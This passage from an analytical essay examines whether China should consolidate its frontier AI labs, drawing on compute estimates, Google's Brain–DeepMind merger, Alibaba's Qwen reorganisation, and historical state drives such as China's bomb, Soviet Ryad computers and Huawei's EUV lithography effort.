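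Provincial rivalry looks more wasteful. Lin counts more than 30 provincial governments that finance AI companies of their own choosing, often against Beijing's priorities. In its AI plan, Anhui justifies its investments by citing competition with other regions. When a province buys chips for a weak local favourite, frontier labs can't use them. Beijing could reduce this waste by restraining the provinces, without merging Moonshot with Zhipu.

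### Robin Li's argument

Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has argued since 2023 that China has too many competing base models, the general-purpose models on which developers build products. Each takes a lot of compute and money to train, and most have few users. Li thinks society would gain more if companies built applications on a handful of good ones. He had an interest in saying so, because Baidu already had a base model, Ernie, and wanted developers to build on it, but he could still be right about the waste.

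Technical reports make it possible to estimate part of the duplication among the leading labs. The table applies the formula used above for GLM-130B to three recent models.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5, February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
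| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

The three runs add up to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If one lab had spent all of this on a single model, the run would have been twice the size of DeepSeek's. That is a real gain, but a modest one for merging three labs, because DeepSeek's run already accounts for half of the total. Moonshot claimed a gain of about the same size from switching to Muon.

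The estimate leaves out later reinforcement learning, the experiments before each run, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which have more chips. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, adds Alibaba and Xiaomi to the companies with models of more than a trillion parameters. The experiments probably account for most of the duplication, since they use most of a lab's research compute. But some of the repetition is useful. The three models in the table differ in design, and a result is much more reliable when a rival has reproduced it on its own data than when only the original lab has reported it.

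Li's argument is strongest against the developers at the bottom of the market. A company that trains a weak copy of a model it could have downloaded uses up chips and produces no new knowledge. Most such companies now have little reason to train their own models, because Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek release far better ones for free.

### Fewer models and more serious contenders

This helps explain why Graylin saw the field shrink in Shanghai in July 2026, while The Information found it getting more crowded in October. The three newcomers are the game developer miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan.

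Graylin was counting everything on display, including models that small firms had trained or adapted for one industry, while The Information was describing rich companies that build large models from scratch. Open publication gives small firms less reason to train their own models, because they can download K3, but it helps rich newcomers, who can take latent attention, Muon and sparse attention from published papers and start only a few months behind the leaders. Price cuts also do more harm to a firm that depends on selling access to its model than to one that sells phones or games.

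So the market is already removing much of the duplication Li complained about, without reducing the number of strong teams. If the newcomers only repeat what the leaders have done, they will add to the waste by bidding for scarce chips. Xiaomi's sliding-window attention suggests at least one of them is trying something different.

### What a merger could still add

Labs already get most of what a merger could offer in model design and optimisers from each other's published work. For these methods, merging Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek would do little more than save some months of delay. The remaining case for a merger depends on things the labs don't release in papers or weights.

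Compute is the most obvious resource that labs don't share by publishing their work. A lab that reads about sparse attention can use its own chips better, but it doesn't get any of DeepSeek's chips. To use more chips for its largest training run, it would still have to rent or pool them.

Training data also stays mostly private. Labs publish how they prepared it and how many tokens they used, but not the text itself. Moonshot, for example, had a model rewrite factual texts in different styles so that K2 could learn more from them. When an early version of K2 trained ten times on the original texts, it answered 23.8 percent of a set of factual questions correctly. With ten different rewritings, each used once, it answered 28.9 percent. Any lab can copy the method, but it must use its own compute to produce text that Moonshot already has. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*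 lists K3's training data and methods among the details Moonshot withheld at launch.

Labs share only some of their failed experiments. Zhipu published its disappointing results with sliding windows and Gated DeltaNet, which are useful to anyone who plans to convert an existing model. But the labs choose which failures to report, and tend to pick ones that make their final design look good. Only people who worked at Moonshot or DeepSeek know most of what went wrong there.

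Engineering for Chinese chips falls in between. DeepSeek tested a program that speeds up mixture-of-experts models by 1.5 to 1.7 times on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but with the V4 report it released a version for Nvidia's software. It released its production code for Huawei chips in December. Zhipu adapted GLM-5 to seven makes of Chinese chips, and later tripled the speed of GLM-5.3-Flash on domestic hardware. A shared engineering team could do work like this once for all the labs, without a full merger.

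Publication also has a drawback that a closed national project would avoid. American labs can read the same papers, and they have more chips to apply the methods. An improvement that every lab adopts advances the frontier but may leave the capability gap unchanged. Chinese labs also use ideas from elsewhere. Muon came from outside them, and Raschka traces the compressed experts in K3 to a design that Nvidia used in an open model. Still, the leading American companies publish much less about their best models than Moonshot or DeepSeek do, so China probably gives away more at the frontier than it gets back through papers.

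Open sharing will also last only as long as companies find it worthwhile. Graylin judged that Chinese labs publish their weights more for commercial than for political reasons. Lab leaders reported no government pressure to close their models and described Alibaba's choice to keep some models closed as a business decision. Releasing weights helps a lab that is little known or slightly behind win foreign users. A lab that took a clear lead would have more to sell and more secrets to protect, so it might close its models. Beijing may also restrict open release for its own reasons. If the best labs closed their models and stayed separate, each would have to rediscover what the others knew, and the argument for merging them would be much stronger.

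## Mergers and reorganisations inside one company: Google DeepMind and Alibaba's Qwen

Separate labs can share methods through papers and open weights, but not chips or managers. Google and Alibaba have both tried to combine chips and management as well across their own teams. Google merged its two main AI research groups in April 2023, when it trailed OpenAI, and it has since caught up. In early 2026, Alibaba planned to split its Qwen team by function and merge the parts with other teams. Qwen's technical lead resigned, though Alibaba's models kept improving.

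### Why Google merged Brain and DeepMind

Google started Google Brain in 2011 and bought DeepMind, a London lab, in 2014. The Next Web reports that the two groups developed a rivalry during their nine years under the same owner, so common ownership evidently doesn't end competition between teams.

Each group trained its own large language models. Dean recalled on the Latent Space podcast that he wrote a one-page memo saying Google was "being stupid by fragmenting our resources." The table applies the formula used above for GLM-130B to the groups' best-known models of 2021 and 2022.

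| Model | Group | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | Brain and others at Google | 540 billion | 0.78 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

If Google had put all this compute into one model, the run would have been only about 40 percent larger than PaLM's. The late arrival of DeepMind's Chinchilla findings probably did more harm than the split in compute. They showed that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, but PaLM, which Google presented a week later, had trained on 1.4 tokens per parameter. By Chinchilla's rule, PaLM's compute would have suited a model of about 145 billion parameters trained on 2.9 trillion tokens. DeepMind had the better training rule but far less compute. Sharing the findings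 earlier might have fixed this without a merger, but a single group would also have needed someone willing to question the bigger model.

By April 2023, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Google had no product as good. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to keep from falling behind. In a letter to staff (Google DeepMind, 2023), Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind and became head of the merged group, said the group needed to work faster, collaborate more closely and simplify how it made decisions. The new group combined both research staffs with Google's computing power. A scientific board with members from the old groups would oversee the direction of research. Dean, Brain's best-known leader, became chief scientist and reported directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

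Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023, less than eight months after the merger. The largest version followed in February 2024, 11 months after GPT-4. The time between the merger and the first release understates how long Gemini took to develop, because Hassabis's letter mentions months of earlier coordination among the leaders, and Gemini was already in training in May 2023.

### Google's chips, money and people

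In late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 models compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's best. Dean credits the merger with some of this progress. He told Goldman (2024), in *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean*, that merging gave Google a better set of ideas and let it "pool the compute" for one large effort instead of several fragmented ones. He and Hassabis had leading roles in the merged group, so they were unlikely to call the merger a mistake.

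Chips and money can't fully explain Google's recovery, because Google already had plenty of both, including its own AI chips (TPUs), when it fell behind. But its priorities changed at about the same time as its organisation, because ChatGPT made language models urgent for the whole company. Fortune (2026) links the recovery to a renewed "shipping culture" and to co-founder Sergey Brin, who returned to the office in 2023 and later recommended 60-hour weeks.

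Google also paid to bring back a researcher it had lost, which few merged labs could afford to do on the same scale. Noam Shazeer, whom the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls the person most responsible for the current AI revolution, left Google in 2021 to start Character.AI. He returned in 2024 as part of a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion and became one of Gemini's leaders.

The merger probably helped Google catch up, mainly by ending the argument over which group's model would get the chips. Pichai could have ended it without merging the staffs by giving one group's model priority, but the other group would then have had less reason to help. Anthropic, founded in 2021, reached the same level without any merger, so frontier work doesn't require a large consolidated group.

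There is less evidence about friction. Geoffrey Hinton, one of Brain's most famous researchers, resigned within two weeks of the announcement, but he did so to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Shazeer had left two years before the merger. Neither departure is much evidence of how Brain's researchers felt about working under DeepMind's chief executive.

### How Alibaba reorganised Qwen

Staff at Alibaba objected much more openly. The Qwen team belonged to Tongyi Lab, the research arm run by Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, Zhou Jingren. Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* puts the core team at slightly more than 100 people, compared with nearly 2,000 at ByteDance's equivalent. Lin Junyang had led Qwen since 2022. His team handled its own pre-training, the first phase of training on a huge body of text, and post-training, the later phase that shapes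 the model's behaviour. It also began building its own infrastructure group in mid-2025.

As Qwen grew, it expanded into areas that other Tongyi teams already covered. Its speech models overlapped with the Bailing team's work, its image models with the Wan team's, and its work on models for robots with a third team's, according to Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* (2026).

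Lin supported some consolidation. From 2025 he tried to bring together the people working on language, images, video and code, and his team proposed merging with Wan. Because the merger fell through, his team built Qwen-Image, one of the duplicate projects, itself.

In early 2026, Tongyi Lab planned a different kind of consolidation, with specialists grouped by function. It would divide the Qwen team into groups for pre-training, post-training, visual understanding and image generation, and merge each group with the corresponding staff elsewhere in the lab. But Lin wanted everyone who worked on a model to be in one team, because he thought the stages of training depended on one another. The plan also left him with fewer people to manage.

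He submitted his resignation on 3 March and announced it just after midnight. Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, left the same day, and Cheng reports that several younger researchers handed in resignation letters. Hui Binyuan, who ran Qwen's coding work, had left for Meta in January. Zhou Hao, a recent recruit from Google DeepMind, took over post-training.

About 12 hours after Lin's announcement, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, and other senior managers met the staff. They said the company was expanding Qwen and that the changes had nothing to do with internal politics. Alibaba's head of personnel admitted that managers had communicated the plan badly. Employees asked why outside start-ups could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while Qwen ran short. Zhou Jingren blamed "historical reasons", according to Geopolitechs, and said a broader plan was coming.

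The next day, Alibaba announced that Wu, Zhou Jingren and the group's chief technology officer would lead a task force to mobilise resources from the whole company, according to Pan and Chen of Reuters. Zhou Jingren kept control of Tongyi Lab. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Revamps AI Structure With New Tech Committee* (2026) reports that in another reshuffle in April, Wu took charge of a new AI technology committee and Zhou Jingren gave up his cloud job to concentrate on the models.

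*Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026) cites an insider who gives a different reason for Lin's exit. Alibaba uses "racehorse" contests, in which several teams work on the same important project. Lin had been competing with Steven Hoi, another senior scientist under Zhou Jingren, and Zhou Hao was about to become another rival. On this account, Lin left because there was too much internal competition, which would make his departure poor evidence against consolidation.

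Both explanations rely on unnamed insiders, and both could be true. Lin's team was about to lose several of its functions, so he is unlikely to have welcomed another rival of equal rank. But the timing fits the reorganisation better, since Hoi had been at Tongyi Lab for six months and, according to Lu's source, Lin was winning.

### Qwen's releases before and after

According to Cheng, an investor told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that if the group left, Qwen could fall six months to a year behind while Alibaba rebuilt the team. Alibaba's releases since then don't show a delay that long.

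Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026) gives the best independent measure of quality before the reorganisation, and Alibaba Cloud's *Model, AI infrastructure updates, AI-native platform and agent products released* cites the same index for May. The August scores come from *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Artificial Analysis had revised the index by then, so scores in the table are comparable only within the same row.

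| Model | Release in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | January | 40, behind DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 (both 42) and Kimi K2.5 (47) |
| Qwen3.5 | 16 February | Some Alibaba executives considered it half-finished |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2 April | Top of a leaderboard, according to Caixin Global |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 56.6, first among Chinese models and fifth worldwide |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August | 58, behind Kimi K3 (60) |
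| Qwen4-Max | 16 November | Strong on one coding test, weak on another |

The April model is weak evidence about the new organisation, because Lin's team must have done much of the work on it. He probably also contributed a lot to Qwen3.7-Max, which was released 11 weeks after he resigned. The August and November models are better evidence. On the revised index, Qwen3.8-Max scored 11 points more than Qwen3.7-Max. Alibaba said Qwen3.8-Max beat Kimi K3 on key benchmarks, according to Fortune's *Alibaba says its latest Qwen AI model beats Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026), but it scored two points below K3 on the independent index.

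Qwen4-Max is harder to rank against other models. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that by Alibaba's own figures it scored 75.7 on the DeepSWE coding test, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. It scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line, compared with 67.2 for Kimi K3.1. Alibaba also reported that the average cost per task on an internal test fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max.

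Since February, the gaps between releases in the table have grown from 45 days to 47, 76 and then 105. This could be a late effect of losing experienced staff, but newer models are also larger and take longer to train.

Alibaba was behind three Chinese rivals in January and close to the best of them in August, so the reorganisation did no obvious lasting damage and may even have helped. But Wu also promised Qwen more of the company's resources at the same time, after staff had complained for months about a shortage of chips. The same team under Lin might have done even better with those chips. As at Google, nobody can separate the effect of the new structure from the effect of the new priority that came with it.

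### What one management changes

A single queue for compute is the clearest gain in both cases. It helps even when it adds no chips, because with separate queues jobs can wait at one cluster while another is idle. In the simplest model of queues, jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length. If a cluster runs one job at a time and is busy 80 percent of the time, the average wait is four times the average running time. If two such clusters share a queue, the wait falls to about 1.8 times the running time, with the same chips and the same workload.

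Even within one company, someone still has to decide whose computing jobs run first. Alibaba owned both Qwen and a large cloud business, yet paying customers got chips more easily than its own researchers did. A state project would face the same choice between research and users, and would also have to handle requests from ministries.

Ending duplicate projects is less clearly a gain. Google wanted one Gemini instead of several competing models. Alibaba and ByteDance could order their teams to stop duplicating work, but they deliberately have some teams race on the same problem. Their managers presumably think a second attempt is worth the extra resources, at least when nobody knows which approach will work. A merged national lab could also run such contests, but Lu's account suggests that they can drive away the people who win them.

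A merger disrupts research before it speeds it up. Suppose a merger sets a lab back three months and then makes its research permanently 20 percent faster. The lab regains a fifth of a month every month, so it needs 15 months to make up the lost time. If it loses six months, as in the investor's more optimistic forecast for Qwen, it needs 30. The length of the disruption therefore matters a lot to anyone who expects the most important AI progress within two or three years. Qwen's disruption seems to have been short.

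Qwen's reorganisation was also small, involving one lab of a few hundred people under a manager who stayed in charge throughout. Google's leaders had months to prepare their merger. Neither case is much of a guide to how long it would take to combine thousands of people from companies that had never worked together.

When researchers leave, their former company loses more than the country does. In August, Lin announced Pragmatik Labs, a new company that builds AI agents for computers and physical machines. Osawa and Yang reported in *Former Alibaba Star Researcher Starts New AI Lab, Seeks $2 Billion Valuation* that he had sought a valuation of about $2 billion. Yicai Global (2026) reported in May that he had recruited staff from ByteDance and Tencent. Although Qwen lost its leader, China now has another lab, which may try something Alibaba would have rejected. Hui's move to Meta, however,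 was a loss for China as well.

A merger also makes more research depend on one person's judgement. Lin thought that model teams should be integrated, but Zhou Jingren's lab planned to divide them. Nobody has settled which approach is better, and Chinese companies have made different choices. According to Geopolitechs, ByteDance organises its main Doubao models by stage of training, while Tencent has put training and infrastructure under one technical leader. If Alibaba chose badly, its competitors could do better and hire its unhappy researchers, whereas a merged national lab would have no such competitors in China.

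### Merging companies with different owners

Google could announce its merger in a day because it already owned both groups. The Chinese labs have different owners, some with public shareholders, and Liang Wenfeng alone controls DeepSeek. Beijing could still order a merger, but someone would have to value each company. The valuations would affect researchers directly, since start-ups usually pay partly in shares. Zhipu's market value fell by about 30 percent between mid-June and early September 2026, so the valuation date alone could determine whether its staff kept or lost a large part of their savings. Engineers from different companies would also learn that they earned very different amounts for similar work.

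Both of Google's groups trained on TPUs and used much of the same software. China's labs use a mix of chips, so they don't have that advantage. A shared queue helps when a job can run on whichever cluster is free, but an idle Huawei cluster doesn't shorten the wait for a job that can run only on Nvidia chips.

Merging labs also means choosing who leads. When Alibaba tried to reduce one technical lead's responsibilities, he left within days. A national merger would reduce the responsibilities of most of the founders and chief scientists at half a dozen companies at once. Google had only one rival leader to accommodate, and it could offer him a post at the top of the company.

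A state merger might, though, lose fewer people than a private one. Lin could leave Alibaba because investors and other large companies wanted him. Zhou Chang, another former head of Alibaba's model work, moved to ByteDance in 2024, and Alibaba brought an arbitration case over his non-compete agreement (Caixin Global, 2026). If ByteDance, Tencent and the start-ups all belonged to one project, a researcher who disliked its leadership would have few other places in China to work, and Beijing can restrict travel abroad.

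Researchers who can't leave wouldn't necessarily contribute as much, because they can still stop volunteering ideas. Managers would also have less reason to listen to them if they knew that nobody could resign. Alibaba's staff had complained about the shortage of chips for a long time, but the chief executive promised them the whole group's resources only after Lin and others quit.

Beijing would also have to stop other parts of the state from funding researchers who leave a consolidated lab. The investors in Lin's new lab, Pragmatik Labs, include Tencent, two venture capital firms and a 10-billion-yuan fund financed entirely by the Shanghai government, according to *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money* (Dina, 2026). Lin had left Alibaba's reorganised Qwen lab five months earlier.

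## Earlier state-run drives: China's bomb, Soviet computers and lithography machines

Unlike Google and Alibaba, which reorganised their own teams, a government that merges separate labs has to take people and equipment from institutions that would rather keep them. China has done this before. Under what officials call the whole-nation system (*juguo tizhi*), the state picks a goal and draws staff, money and materials from wherever it can find them. Officials now speak of a "new" whole-nation system that gives companies a bigger role. In AI, according to the Jamestown Foundation, the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to apply breakthroughs on a large scale.

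China's atomic bomb is the best-known success of the whole-nation system. Critics of state concentration can point to the Soviet Union, which replaced its competing computer designs with one family modelled on IBM's and stayed years behind. China is still trying to build its own machines for making advanced chips, with mixed results so far.

### The atomic and hydrogen bombs

Mao Zedong and other leaders decided to start an atomic programme on 15 January 1955, at a meeting where scientists showed them uranium samples from southern China. They had very few specialists. China's only nuclear physics institute had a scientific staff of 90 at the end of 1954, according to *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976* (Wang, 2010). Three years later it had 550, but only about 20 were senior researchers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which ran the institute, had first choice of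 scientists returning from abroad.

With about 20 senior physicists, two rival bomb projects would have made little sense. China's AI labs have far more people to draw on.

The programme also had Soviet help. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) reconstructs it from Chinese and Russian archives. In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints, and equipment for enriching uranium. It sent 640 specialists according to Russian sources, though a former Chinese vice-minister remembered more than 1,000. Moscow limited what they could discuss. Each bomb expert could lecture only on the part of a 1951 design that he had been responsible for, and some Soviet advisers were so afraid of revealing secrets that they repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers.

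Soviet help ended after Mao shelled an island off Taiwan in 1958 without consulting Moscow. In June 1959 the Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (1959) wrote that sending the model bomb could wreck its test-ban talks with the West. By late August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home. The Soviet Union had promised to help build 30 industrial projects. Nine were complete that September, and another nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials.

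China responded by concentrating its resources further. In April 1960 the programme put enriched uranium ahead of plutonium because the plutonium site was behind schedule. In July 1961 the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee (1961) ordered 86 senior technical staff and 92 managers and officials to be transferred to the ministry in charge of the bomb before October. The coal ministry had to give up an experienced team of shaft diggers, the health ministry about 50 doctors and medical researchers, and the trade unions a large sanatorium. Some factories had to fill the nuclear ministry's orders before anyone else's.

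China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967, 32 months later. The United States took more than seven years to get from one to the other.

Historians disagree about how much of this China owed to the Soviet Union. Shen and Xia argue that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six Soviet aid agreements. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, an essay on the programme's management, concludes that the programme never depended on Soviet aid. It relies on work by Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng, who found that China was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviet Union withdrew its support. These claims can both be true, because Soviet engineers had already designed plants, supplied equipment and trained Chinese staff by then. Publishers Weekly's review of *China Builds the Bomb*, a history by John Lewis and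 Xue Litai, says that Soviet help was critical at the start but that the Chinese did most of the work themselves, which fits both claims.

The hydrogen bomb is a better test of concentration, because Soviet specialists had never been allowed to share anything beyond the 1951 atomic design. Chinese physicists knew a hydrogen bomb was possible, but nobody had told them how to make one.

The programme cost about 10.7 billion yuan in 1957 prices, according to the essay. That is more than 3,800 times what the physics institute spent in 1957, so most of the money must have gone on mines, factories and test sites. Under an official guideline of July 1958, all other reconstruction projects would "have to take second place."

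The bomb program took people as well as money from other sciences, though nobody can say what those people would have discovered otherwise. Wang Ganchang, a physicist trained in Berlin, led a group that discovered a new subatomic particle at an international laboratory near Moscow in 1959. He then became one of the bomb's main architects, and his whole institute and most of China's leading physicists joined the effort. Scientists had foreseen the problem in 1956, when they complained that the draft of a twelve-year science plan neglected basic research, and Premier Zhou Enlai added a 56th task, on theory. The pull on talent lasted for decades. Physics Today's *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964-1996* describes Fudan University in Shanghai as still sending its best graduates into weapons work when an American visitor had dinner there in 1990.

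Officials concentrated the work without directing the research. The same essay gives much of the credit to Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge, who let scientists decide how to do their daily work and later had this written into rules for research. Political leaders still made the big decisions. When bad weather threatened the 1964 test, Zhou agreed to a delay and then sent the report to eight other leaders for approval, according to ThePrint.

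Nie and his allies also had to protect the scientists from their own government. In 1957, according to the essay, a political campaign branded 30 percent of Peking University's physics graduates as "rightists" and sent them to the countryside. The bomb programme did better than the rest of Chinese science partly because the rest had so little protection. That makes it hard to separate the effect of pooling scientists from that of protecting them from politics.

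### The Soviet Union's IBM-compatible computers

By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had many computer designs and few common standards. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, by Viktor Przhijalkovskiy, who later became the family's chief designer, counts 26 institutes and design bureaus developing computers and their parts, and more than 30 factories making them. The most advanced machine, the BESM-6, used six-bit bytes, while the Minsk-32 used seven-bit bytes. Programs and storage devices made for one computer often didn't work with another.

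In 1964 IBM had announced the System/360, a family of computers, from small to large, that all ran the same programs. The Soviet radio ministry wanted a similar family and named the project Ryad, or "row". It first turned to Sergei Lebedev's Moscow institute, which had designed the BESM-6, but the institute was busy with its own machines and sceptical of IBM's approach. In January 1967 an expert commission recommended that Ryad adopt IBM's architecture, the instructions and data formats that programs rely on, so that Soviet machines could run IBM's software. A less prominent design bureau took over the project the next month.

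The argument resumed in 1969, when some officials preferred to work with the British company ICL or Germany's Siemens. In December the government confirmed the choice of IBM. Two people on the losing side left the project: Bashir Rameev, who had designed the rival Ural computers, and Mikhail Sulim, the deputy minister who had started Ryad. The real decision may have come earlier, around 1964. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalls that a senior Soviet academician leaked it to the journal about ten years before that issue.

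By then five East European allies had joined. Officials said the project employed 20,000 scientists and engineers, and 300,000 technicians and workers at 70 factories.

The best argument for Ryad was software. The chairman of the expert commission told colleagues in 1969 that the Soviet Union's stock of programs was about where America's had been in 1960. V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, writes in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that nobody in the country was seriously trying to write a full operating system like the one IBM already had. IBM programs also used a third to two-thirds as much memory as similar programs for the BESM-6. Shared standards also let one factory design a disk drive while another designed the processor.

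The CIA judged in *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) that copying a proven design had removed many of the risks and in some cases saved time and staff. The Ryad computers came fairly close to their original speed targets, except at the top of the range.

| Model planned in 1967 | Planned speed (operations per second) | Machine delivered | Speed | Development completed |
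|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-20 | 10,000 to 20,000 | ES-1020 | 20,000 | 1971 |
| R-100 | 100,000 | ES-1030 | 70,000 | 1972 |
| R-500 | 500,000 | ES-1050 | 450,000 | 1973 |
| R-2000 | 2 million | ES-1060 | Postponed to the second series | Late 1970s |

But the planners had meant the R-500 to perform about as well as the BESM-6, which passed its state tests in 1967. The fastest Soviet machine of the first series was therefore not much faster than a Soviet design six years older.

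Judging by prototype dates, the Soviet Union's Ryad computers, which copied IBM's, neither caught up nor fell further behind, at least until 1976. The first Ryad prototypes appeared in 1971, six or seven years after IBM's first System/360 machines. The first prototypes of the second Ryad series came in 1976, five or six years after IBM's next family, the System/370. The CIA put the Soviet lag at about seven years in the mid-1970s but expected it to grow, with Soviet users in the late 1980s working on the equivalent of Western machines from the early 1970s.

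Keeping the separate institutes might not have been better. *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) uses declassified archives to show that Soviet leaders had recognised by 1967 that the gap was growing despite all their earlier efforts, so competing designs weren't closing it either. But it also concludes that the interests of individual departments shaped the decision and that the authorities ignored other options from leading scientists.

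The rivalry among Soviet computer institutes also differed from the one among Chinese AI labs. Levin describes institutes absorbed in supplying influential customers with machines they had already designed. Users couldn't easily switch because their programs wouldn't run on another institute's computer. Moonshot's customers can switch to DeepSeek in minutes, and each lab can read the other's technical reports.

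The engineers who took part still disagree about what Ryad destroyed. *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, by Malinovsky, describes the political intrigue and personal struggles around it. Levin replies that Malinovsky makes too much of the 1969 quarrel over IBM and ICL, because the two systems were very similar. He seems right about that, but the larger charge against Ryad is that either choice would have pushed aside the Soviet Union's own general-purpose designs. By 1980, according to the CIA, Ryad made up essentially the whole Soviet and East European effort in general-purpose computers. Some original work survived elsewhere, such as the PS-2000, a fast Soviet computer that Levin praises and that was incompatible with Ryad.

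Lebedev's advice shows how hard it is to know which dissenters to listen to. In 1967 he told Levin that he saw no point in making small and large computers compatible, because they would do different jobs. IBM's success suggests that he was wrong. But he also wanted more minicomputers, and networks that would let people use the most powerful machines remotely. Levin admits in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that Ryad systems that could serve many users at their own screens arrived only around 1985 to 1987, when personal computers were about to replace them. Ryad's lead institute had shown no interest in combining its computers with minicomputers. Another institute was able to build some of these systems because it was still separate.

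Ryad was only a partial merger. Sulim wanted to create its lead institute by combining the existing ones in Moscow, but their directors refused, partly because they feared disappearing into what Levin calls a "common pot". A Soviet deputy minister could neither persuade nor force them. One director agreed in late 1968, in return for leading the new institute. Some duplication also survived. Hungary and Czechoslovakia insisted on building machines incompatible with the main line, and different countries repeated some of the same research.

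The project added its own bureaucracy in January 1969, when it gave military inspectors control over the final stages of development. Przhijalkovskiy thinks the inspectors made the computers heavier and more expensive and slowed development, though the armed forces bought no more than a fifth of the output. Levin remembers no serious objections and thinks military standards were good for quality, but he concedes that the computers weren't reliable enough. Przhijalkovskiy is more convincing, because he describes sharp criticism from Hungary, Czechoslovakia and the project's own branch in Minsk.

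China's AI developers face the Soviet problem with standards mainly in their chips. Labs have to adapt a model separately to each Chinese make of chip, and common standards could greatly reduce that work. Beijing could press chipmakers to agree on such standards without merging any labs.

### Lithography machines

Lithography machines print circuits on silicon with light. The finest features need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells machines that use it, at about $250 million each. Lasers in the machine hit molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning it into a plasma that gives off the light, and extremely precise mirrors focus it. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, partly because of US pressure on the Dutch government.

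Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had finished a prototype lithography machine early that year. The state runs the project as part of its semiconductor strategy. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and research institutes that employs thousands of engineers, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on progress. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and neither Huawei nor the government commented.

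The project recruited former ASML engineers, some of whom work under false names. A state institute in Changchun worked out how to bring the light into the prototype's optical system. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from foreign machines while a camera films each desk. They get a bonus when they succeed. AI research would be hard to organise this way, because nobody has a finished frontier model's training process to take apart.

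The prototype produced EUV light but had made no working chips by the time of the report. It is many times larger than ASML's machines, which weigh 180 tons, because attempts to match their size failed. Its main weakness is its optics, because Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's optics, doesn't supply China.

The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. In July 2026, Chinese contacts told Graylin and colleagues that usable domestic EUV machines were roughly five years away, around 2031. The 2031 date doesn't necessarily mean a delay, because a prototype can make its first chips well before a factory can depend on machines like it. ASML had its first prototype in 2001, and commercial chips took until 2019. China would have to do the same in about six years. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters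 that China has the advantage of knowing the method works. ASML's chief executive said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years".

China's experience with older lithography equipment suggests that building a first machine may not end its reliance on imports. Reuters' *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* reports that China began making its own immersion machines in 2026. These use deep ultraviolet light and print coarser features. Yet China still provided about 16 percent of ASML's net sales in the first half of that year, and its chipmakers were buying many of the company's less advanced machines.

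Secrecy has removed one of the usual benefits of pooling, because Huawei keeps its teams isolated and unaware of each other's work. Staff on the semiconductor teams often sleep at work and can't go home during the week. Isolation may be tolerable when building a machine, if one team can build a light source to a specification while another polishes mirrors. It would probably do more harm in a model lab, where a change to the training data or the optimiser can disrupt everything else. Lin Junyang's objection to dividing up the Qwen team would apply even more strongly to teams that can't talk to one another.

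Huawei's project is also a poor model for a merger of AI labs because it didn't have to combine successful competitors. No Chinese company had an EUV machine to sell, and the institutes mostly brought different skills, so nobody had to abandon a working product. Asia Times reports that Chinese scientists are also trying other ways to build EUV machines, so China hasn't committed to a single design.

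### Known targets and moving targets

The three cases only partly support the idea that concentration works when everyone knows what the target is. People who favour state drives for some technologies but not others often make this argument.

| | Bomb | Ryad computers | EUV machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the target known? | Yes, other countries had tested bombs | Yes, in detail | Yes, ASML's machines were on sale elsewhere |
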